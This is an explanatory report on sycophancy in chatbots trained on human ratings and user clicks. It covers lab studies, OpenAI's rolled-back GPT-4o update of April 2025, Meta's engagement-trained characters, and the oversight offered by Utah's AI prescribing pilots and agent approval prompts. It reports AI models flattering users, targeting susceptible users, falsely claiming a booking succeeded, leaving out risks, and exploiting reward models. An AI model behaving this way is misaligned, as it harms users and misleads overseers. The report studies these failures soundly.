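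But a small gap in the data can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. If agreement with a false belief had that advantage, training at β = 0.1 would raise its share from 10% to 79%. The much smaller lean in Community Alignment, about 52.5 to 47.5, would raise it to 23%. These figures are only illustrative, because the gaps were measured over valid claims as well as false ones. A reward model might learn to distinguish valid claims from false ones. It might also learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the dataset were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this second risk, but they didn't train a model on any of the three datasets, so they can't say which happens.

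*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or reduced it in the other five. In one family, the largest rise on a test of agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

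Yang and colleagues attribute sycophancy mainly to the example answers that models learn to imitate, but human ratings may still contribute. Developers often generate these examples with larger commercial models that have had preference training themselves, so a small model may copy sycophancy that began with human ratings. The preferred answers in all three model families' comparison data were also slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity. The preference training in this study used DPO and a related method at each developer's chosen settings, so the results don't show how stronger optimisation would affect sycophancy.

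### Sycophancy without human raters

Replacing human raters with a model would not necessarily help. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed a written rubric for a value such as supportiveness or empathy. Another model, Claude Opus, had written the rubrics without any mention of sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

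For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of the model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 points, and the first copy had the higher rate for all 20 values. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about two points. The team had picked these values from several thousand because they seemed likely to produce the effect. With 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some values and negative for others.

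The largest effect in the Meta study came from giving models information about the user, and it involved no training. Many assistants store such information and place it before each new question. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. An assistant that passes every sycophancy test run without a profile could therefore be more sycophantic with the users it has the most information about.

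### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery does harm, using personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They first found that 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of those cases. In one case, which The Decoder quotes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

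The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), this was GPT-4o with an instruction to treat the user's actions either as justified or as unjustified. The table shows how much the sycophantic reply changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one:

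| Measure | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of these letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a human had written the reply changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

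People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would be training it to give that advice. The effect also appeared in real conflicts, which are the closest to ordinary use, though it was weakest there.

The experiments compare flattery with criticism and have no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty, perhaps more than they should. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral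 chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues had found that people often take a neutral reply as quiet approval. If they did so here, the neutral chatbot partly had the same effect as the sycophantic one, and the comparison understates the harm.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it and found it more helpful. They also became less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The difference was small, but it appeared after only about ten conversations.

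In a separate study, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

### What users like and what is good for them

A man who stayed away from his sister's wedding because of an old quarrel asks an assistant whether he was right. The assistant could assure him that he was protecting himself, or it could acknowledge the quarrel but point out that his sister may feel abandoned and suggest that he call her. He would probably rate the first answer higher. Which answer the assistant should give depends on whether it should serve what he likes, what he would endorse later, or what is good for him.

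There is a serious case for going by what the man likes, since adults usually know their own lives better than a software company does, and comfort has value in itself. But a rating is a poor guide to what someone wants if they are mistaken about what they are getting. Cheng's participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. If the man thinks he is hearing an impartial opinion, his high rating is for impartiality he didn't receive.

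What people say they want from an AI also differs from what they pick. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem. They wanted understanding and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI, and practical advice about equally from both. Yet when other people tried the three chatbots, most chose the validating one. This may be because validation is pleasant at the time, even for people who came for advice. That seems at least as likely as the choice revealing what people really want.

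Asking people to rate advice later avoids some of this. Hindsight ratings worked well for advice about televisions, but personal advice can change the person who later judges it. If the man hears that he was right, he may never call. He may still be grateful for the support a year later, but that would be weak evidence that the advice was good.

A better standard would be which answer he would endorse if he had read both and knew how his sister felt. That is close to what he wants on reflection, but nobody can observe it. In practice, the developer or a rater following the developer's instructions has to estimate it.

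The third possibility, aiming at what is good for him, can be criticized as paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own benefit. A company that has never met the man or his sister has no obvious authority to decide how he should treat her. Its standards may also be local, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population. An assistant can repeat the same mistaken idea of a good life to everyone who asks, which affects far more people than one person's bad advice to a few friends.

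The best answer to this charge is that disagreeing with someone doesn't take any choice away from them. John Stuart Mill, one of the strongest critics of paternalism, held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue with him but not to compel him. The man asked for an opinion and can ignore the one he gets. Training on ratings isn't neutral either, since the developer has still chosen what the man will hear, and flattery influences his judgement without his noticing.

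This answer only justifies telling people things. It doesn't justify refusing to help someone who has heard the objections and decided to go ahead, or leaving out options to steer them. A woman who wants to give up a safe job to paint should get honest figures about what painters earn, and then help with her plan if she still wants it. Someone who has just lost a parent and asks for a few kind words should get them, without an assessment of how they handled the funeral. An assistant that was more insistent in either case could fairly be called paternalistic.

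People's preferences should decide how long an answer is, how gently the assistant gives bad news, and which risks people take with their own lives, but they can't decide matters of fact. The claim that muscle turns into fat is false even if a user prefers to hear it.

The wedding is a harder case than either, because the sister has a stake in it too. The man's rating and his later endorsement both leave out her interests, and an assistant that aimed only at his good would consider her feelings only as far as they affected him. Protecting her wouldn't be paternalistic, since it isn't for his benefit. The kind of penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would help little, because nobody can look up whether he was right to stay away. But an assistant can describe how the day may have looked to his sister without deciding that. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic replies were less likely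 to mention the other person.

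## How user reactions enter the training of deployed chatbots

Besides hired raters, a chatbot's users also judge its answers. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick one of two answers, ask another question, or come back the next day. A reaction that developers can use in training is called a user signal. Developers also use these reactions to choose which version of a model to release, usually through an A/B test. They give the new version to a random group of users and compare that group's behaviour with that of a group using the old version.

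User reactions are free and plentiful, and they usually come from the person who wrote the prompt. But users have no instructions for judging answers, they often can't check an answer before reacting to it, and many like to be agreed with.

### From the chat window to the training data

The Bradley–Terry loss needs two answers to the same prompt, so it can't be applied directly to a thumbs-up, which rates only one. A developer can instead train a classifier to predict the probability that an answer gets a thumbs-up, and use that probability as a reward. Users who never click have no influence on this reward.

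ChatGPT also collects comparisons by sometimes giving a user two answers and asking which is better. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article as reporting that this happened millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what the choices had in common. The people involved called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". In OpenAI's internal tests, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals were hardly any better at science or reasoning, so the choices may have taught the model more about style than substance.

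Other signals require no click. Meta recorded whether a user continued the chat within ten minutes of an answer, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel*. This signal is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose someone asks how to remove the left pedal of a bicycle. If the chatbot correctly explains that the thread is reversed, the user removes the pedal and closes the app. If it gives the usual direction, the user comes back three minutes later to ask why the pedal won't move, so only the wrong answer counts as a success.

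OpenAI trains on the conversations of personal users on its Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*, but users can opt out in the settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out later gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, and a parent can make the choice for a linked teenager's account. OpenAI states elsewhere that authorised staff may also look at chats to improve the models unless the user has opted out.

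OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers or developers who build on its models unless they opt in. The training data therefore probably reflects what people like in private use more than what they need at work. The help article doesn't mention any way to stay out of A/B tests, so people who opt out of training may still influence which version OpenAI releases by using ChatGPT more or less often.

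### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model could learn from thumbs. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, a small Llama model talked to these users, and the team trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases at the start. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four of the situations tested:

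| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to give in to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful | Advice that led them to try it | To leave out the risks |
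| Someone asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Much of this follows from the design, since the simulated users were built to reward bad answers. A more informative result came when the team repeated the first experiment with a mixed population, in which only 2% of users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from background information in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a person was easily convinced. The effect persisted when the background did not describe these users as gullible.

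The other 98% would outweigh them if the model had to give everyone the same answer, but the exact solution from earlier in this report treats each prompt separately. A model that can tell users apart can therefore exploit the minority without losing reward on the majority. Suppose encouragement scores 1 point higher than good advice with a susceptible user, and the reference model offers it once in 10,000 answers. At β = 0.1, the best policy offers it to such users 69% of the time, however few of them there are.

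A model rarely has any information about a paid rater, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about each of them, so it could also exploit their individual weaknesses.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety benchmarks. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but it then learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. A test is unlikely to find such behaviour unless its prompts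 resemble those of the affected users.

No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent typical users. They argue that a small minority who react this way would be enough. The experiment doesn't establish how large that minority is, or whether a company's other rewards would outweigh the minority's clicks. An OpenAI update five months later gave some evidence on the second question.

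### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had been updating ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then used reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave) and user approval. The weight given to each reward affects how the model behaves. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, each combining many small changes that teams had tested separately.

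The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

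A small calculation illustrates how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, the reference model gives both equally often, and each of three changes reduces the gap by 0.15. At β = 0.1, the policy flatters in this proportion of its answers:

| Changes | Score advantage of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
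| One | 0.15 | 18% |
| Two | 0 | 50% |
| All three | −0.15 | 82% |

A team that tested any one change would find a moderate increase in flattery, but only if it measured flattery. These figures are invented. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, or results from retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

#### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts), safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts, and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users who tried the model seemed to like it.

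*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users. One, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

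The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the model's behaviour slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. The company had favourable numbers but unfavourable impressions from a few experienced people. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

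The A/B test was a weak check on a model trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it also measured such ratings, along with choices between pairs of answers and usage. If users tend to favor flattering answers, flattery raises both the reward during training and the model's results in the test. The experts were useful because they judged the model against a description of how it should behave, regardless of user reactions.

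#### The rollback

The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users soon complained of absurd flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, someone asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

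Users' reactions therefore helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. The people who complained had chosen to speak up, so they were not a representative sample either, but they described what was wrong, which a thumbs-up doesn't. Flattery may also please users in a single answer but irritate them once they notice it in every answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

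OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the late-March version that the company restored was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show that training on clicks caused the crises, and some began before the April update. Altman later described serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that the company might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5% to 15% of the population. Williams and colleagues worried that average satisfaction conceals harm to a minority. Both estimates are consistent with that concern, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to single out such users.

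### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company had changed how it uses feedback, but did not explain how.

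OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which appeared three days later, gives more detail. To train GPT-5, the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of such conversations, the most recent GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

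The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from live conversations. But training can improve a sycophancy score without reducing sycophancy, as it can with any score, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured sycophancy with a different grader from the one used in training. OpenAI also still used user signals in GPT-5, which included a router that decides which model answers a question. It trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models and how often they preferred a response, along with measured correctness.

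OpenAI also consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an October 2025 update, and reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its desired behavior in sensitive conversations. Experts who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o.

But many users found GPT-5 cold. That same month, the head of ChatGPT wrote to staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT. According to the article that ziyunli quotes, Altman's memo referred to user signals of the kind used to train GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, the company put the model's remaining daily users at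 0.1% of the total, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them protested. Their attachment is a real preference in one sense, and a developer who counted return visits would have had good reason to keep the model.

According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI released an update in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as ending an answer with a hint of something the user would never believe. A reward for continued conversation would encourage such phrasing, though OpenAI hasn't said that this was the cause.

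By August 2026, user reports were also being used to test models. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and checked how often the new models made errors on the same prompts. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer errors than its predecessor. This seems a better use of user reactions than turning them directly into a reward, because how much users like an answer doesn't affect the score. Users point out a possible mistake, and a grader with web access looks for errors.

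The same release had another conflict between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the June version of the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Unlike those in April 2025, the online experiments measured how often answers were bad, not just how much people liked them. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult. Still, live experiments can miss rare harms, and OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to be critical of numbers that conflict with other evidence.

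The August report includes a test of emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare the GPT-5 figures with newer ones. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending") reported that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when warranted. Some users still complain of flattery, but five informal tests by a journalist for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* gave a better impression.

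### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has published a much fuller account of training on live use. Nie and colleagues describe the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These chats are mainly for entertainment and company, and the stated goal was to increase user engagement. Starting in January 2024, the team built 15 versions, testing the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deploying the other eight afterwards.

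Each round started with users' conversations with the current model. Filters removed chats that failed safety or privacy rules, and a program discarded near-duplicates. The team then adjusted the sample so that at least 10% came from the first turn of a chat and no more than 3% came from any single character. Paid annotators read these conversations, or chatted with the characters themselves, and ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. To keep the reward model from learning superficial patterns, the team removed pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis.

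A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these rankings supplied the main reward. Training then combined imitation of high-scoring answers, a little DPO for urgent fixes, and reinforcement learning. Finally, an A/B test sent about 10% of traffic to the new version for a week, with another 10% as the comparison group.

Nie and colleagues used two measures to judge whether a version had succeeded. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods within the week in which a user engaged at all. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 3/7. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among people who had any, though the paper doesn't specify whether this is counted in messages, minutes or something else. Depth can fall even when nobody chats less. If 100 people send 10 messages each and a new version attracts 20 more who send two each, the average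 drops from 10 to 8.7.

Seven of the eight deployed versions increased engagement. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the increase came from pictures rather than better conversation. Letting users ask for pictures added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and version 10, which could send pictures unasked, gained another 2.1%. The team acknowledges that model updates don't account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

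#### Why clicks made poor rewards

Meta's team trained classifiers to predict five user signals: continuing the chat, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. But the team found them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click only on the final answer. The classifier therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
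- Many clicks come at the end of a chat, where people and characters thank each other and say good night. The classifier learns to like flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the GPT-4o case.
- The balance of positive and negative clicks varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A classifier can predict clicks fairly well by recognising the kind of chat, without judging the answer.
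- A user who is already pleased may click whatever comes next, so the classifier pays too much attention to earlier turns.

The third problem can change the best policy because an answer can change what kind of chat it is. If romantic chats get more thumbs-up, an answer that turns a neutral conversation towards romance may score higher than one that stays on the subject. The best policy would stay the same if every answer to a prompt gained the same amount.

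In the end, the team used two signals, whether users continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, only to help choose which answers the model should imitate. The model still learns from users' behaviour, but choosing among a limited number of existing answers optimises less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

#### Version 12

Version 12, the one that failed, shows over-optimisation in a deployed product. Before each release, Meta estimated progress by how often a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic from staff and contractors. In the A/B test, breadth was practically unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

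Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, stay below 65%, and treat a large gap between the win rates on the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again. The exact threshold is based on few releases and one clear failure, so it may not suit other products. Version 12 also came right after the 18.2% gain in depth, which made further improvement harder. The gap between the two win rates is stronger evidence that something was wrong, and the team could see it before looking at any engagement data.

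Reward models also went out of date quickly. The team tested one that it had trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 on later batches, where guessing would give 50%:

| Batch of comparisons | Accuracy on existing conversations | Accuracy when annotators chatted themselves |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (in training) | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| November 2024 | 55.8% | 50.0% |
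| December 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |

Within a month, the reward model was little better than chance on new conversations. Retraining on each new batch restored its accuracy on that batch without reducing it on earlier ones. The chatbot, its features and its users' requests had all changed, while the team had kept the annotators' guidelines largely the same. Some of the drop may reflect familiar data being easier to judge. But in an A/B test of two otherwise identical models, the one trained on prompts from current traffic achieved 10.6% more depth than the one trained on older prompts.

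Judgements of what is engaging were noisy. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on their labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed near 59% when measured against one random annotator's label.

### What engagement stands for

In InstructGPT, ratings were meant to represent what users want. Meta's annotators instead predicted which answer would keep people engaged, and A/B tests checked their ratings against users' behaviour. Judged by that behaviour, the method worked well, but this leaves open what engagement is a sign of.

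When people talk to a character for fun, engagement is some evidence of enjoyment, because someone who found the chats dull would probably stop. Other measures also improved, which suggests that the model had not merely become more habit-forming. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals and preachy answers became rarer. Most users would presumably welcome these changes on reflection.

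But people also keep doing things they wish they did less. Nie and colleagues say well-being is one of the product's purposes, but the measures they list cover engagement, safety, instruction following and answer style. None tracks whether users felt better afterwards or were glad they had spent the time. A week-long A/B test would miss most such effects anyway.

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. But it does mean a company can't assume its most engaged users are the ones it serves best.

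OpenAI says it doesn't aim for time spent, since a shorter visit is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful. This is more reasonable than counting minutes, and it would correctly count the cyclist with the stuck pedal as well served, provided that he returns with his next question. But HH did well on daily return visits too. The data don't distinguish a person who comes back every evening because the chatbot solves problems at work from one who comes back because, unlike everyone else they talk to, it never disagrees. A developer could learn to tell them apart by asking both, some months later, whether they would have wanted to use it that much.

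## What "human in the loop" means for a chat assistant

"Human in the loop" means only that a person's judgement can change what a system does. The phrase applies to a clinic where a doctor signs or stops each prescription that a program suggests. It also applies to a company that trains a chatbot on ratings and clicks, although the raters can't stop anything. Understanding a particular claim therefore requires knowing who the person is, when they act, what they can see and what they can change.

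| Person | When they act | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | During training | A prompt, some answers to it and the developer's instructions | The reward model, by a few comparisons among many thousands |
| User who presses thumbs-down | After reading an answer | Their own conversation | Later versions, if the developer trains on the click |
| Tester before release | Between training and launch | The answers their own test prompts bring out | The launch, if the company takes their advice |
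| User who has to approve an action | Just before the action | A command, often with a short description | Whether that action goes ahead |

Only the user in the last row has a veto, and it covers a single action. Refusing an action doesn't change the model, so it may propose the same thing again. Testers have only as much power as the company gives them. For example, OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers thought the model felt off.

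### Tendencies and vetoes

In RLHF, people act during training, and their ratings change how likely the model is to give certain answers. A low rating makes similar answers rarer, but no number of ratings makes them impossible, because the exact solution to the training problem multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is never zero.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt 1% of the time, and that answer scores 1 point below the alternatives. At β = 0.1, training cuts its share to about one in 2.2 million. Over ten million such prompts, the model would give the harmful answer four or five times instead of 100,000. But nobody reads those answers before the users do, and the raters who disliked that kind of answer cannot intervene.

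This arrangement is sensible for most conversations. Someone who read one answer every 30 seconds would get through 960 in an eight-hour day, so a popular assistant would need a huge number of people to approve every answer. Christiano and colleagues developed the method because people can't watch everything a system does.

A person who oversees a system at run time, while it is in use, can stop it in one case but doesn't change how it will handle the next. People sometimes distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, from one "on the loop", who watches it work and can step in. By these definitions, RLHF alone provides neither kind of oversight.

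### Physicians in the Utah pilots

On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults who subscribe fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages, in which physicians do less and less:

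| Stage | What physicians review | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, which two physicians must independently approve before the patient gets it | Whether the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | Every case, after the fact and at least weekly | The rest of the treatment |
| Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | The rest of the treatment in those cases, and how the system treats later patients |

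In the last stage, physicians check the system's overall tendencies more than its individual decisions. Suppose it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a certain mistake in 1% of them. On average, the sample will contain one of the ten mistakes, and in about one month in three it will contain none. A physician will very probably come across the problem within six months, but most of the affected patients' prescriptions will have gone without a physician's review unless a side effect or an escalation prompted one.

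To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The second target is weaker than it sounds, because a treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 500 would still have an 82% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100 patients, and a 37% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500. Acne creams are unlikely to do that much harm, which is part of why the company started with them. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI refers patients who need anything other than a topical treatment to clinicians. That limit probably protects patients at least as much as the reviews do, and it stays in place after most of the reviews stop.

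An agreement rate also depends on what information the physicians see. In Utah's earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians judged its recommendations using the information the AI had gathered. They agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

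That comes to six or seven patients in every hundred whose renewal a physician would have delayed. Those renewals were not necessarily wrong, and physicians thought the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. But if physicians review such cases only afterwards, the patient has the medicine before anyone asks for the test. The 91% might also be lower if physicians had questioned the patients themselves, since a summary gives little hint of questions the AI never asked.

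Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", meaning that a vendor may considerably change a tool after it is accepted without repeating the original review. Nolla's chief medical adviser has already told KSL that the company is exploring birth control prescriptions and hopes to treat patients as young as 13.

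Utah's contract with Nolla assigns responsibility for the AI's outputs even when no physician has reviewed them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from those outputs. It also makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the technology.

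### Approving an agent's actions

When a chat assistant works as an agent, its user can be in the position of the physicians in Nolla's first stage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask before running a command or changing a file. This led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

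Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may proceed. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview, and by August it was the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

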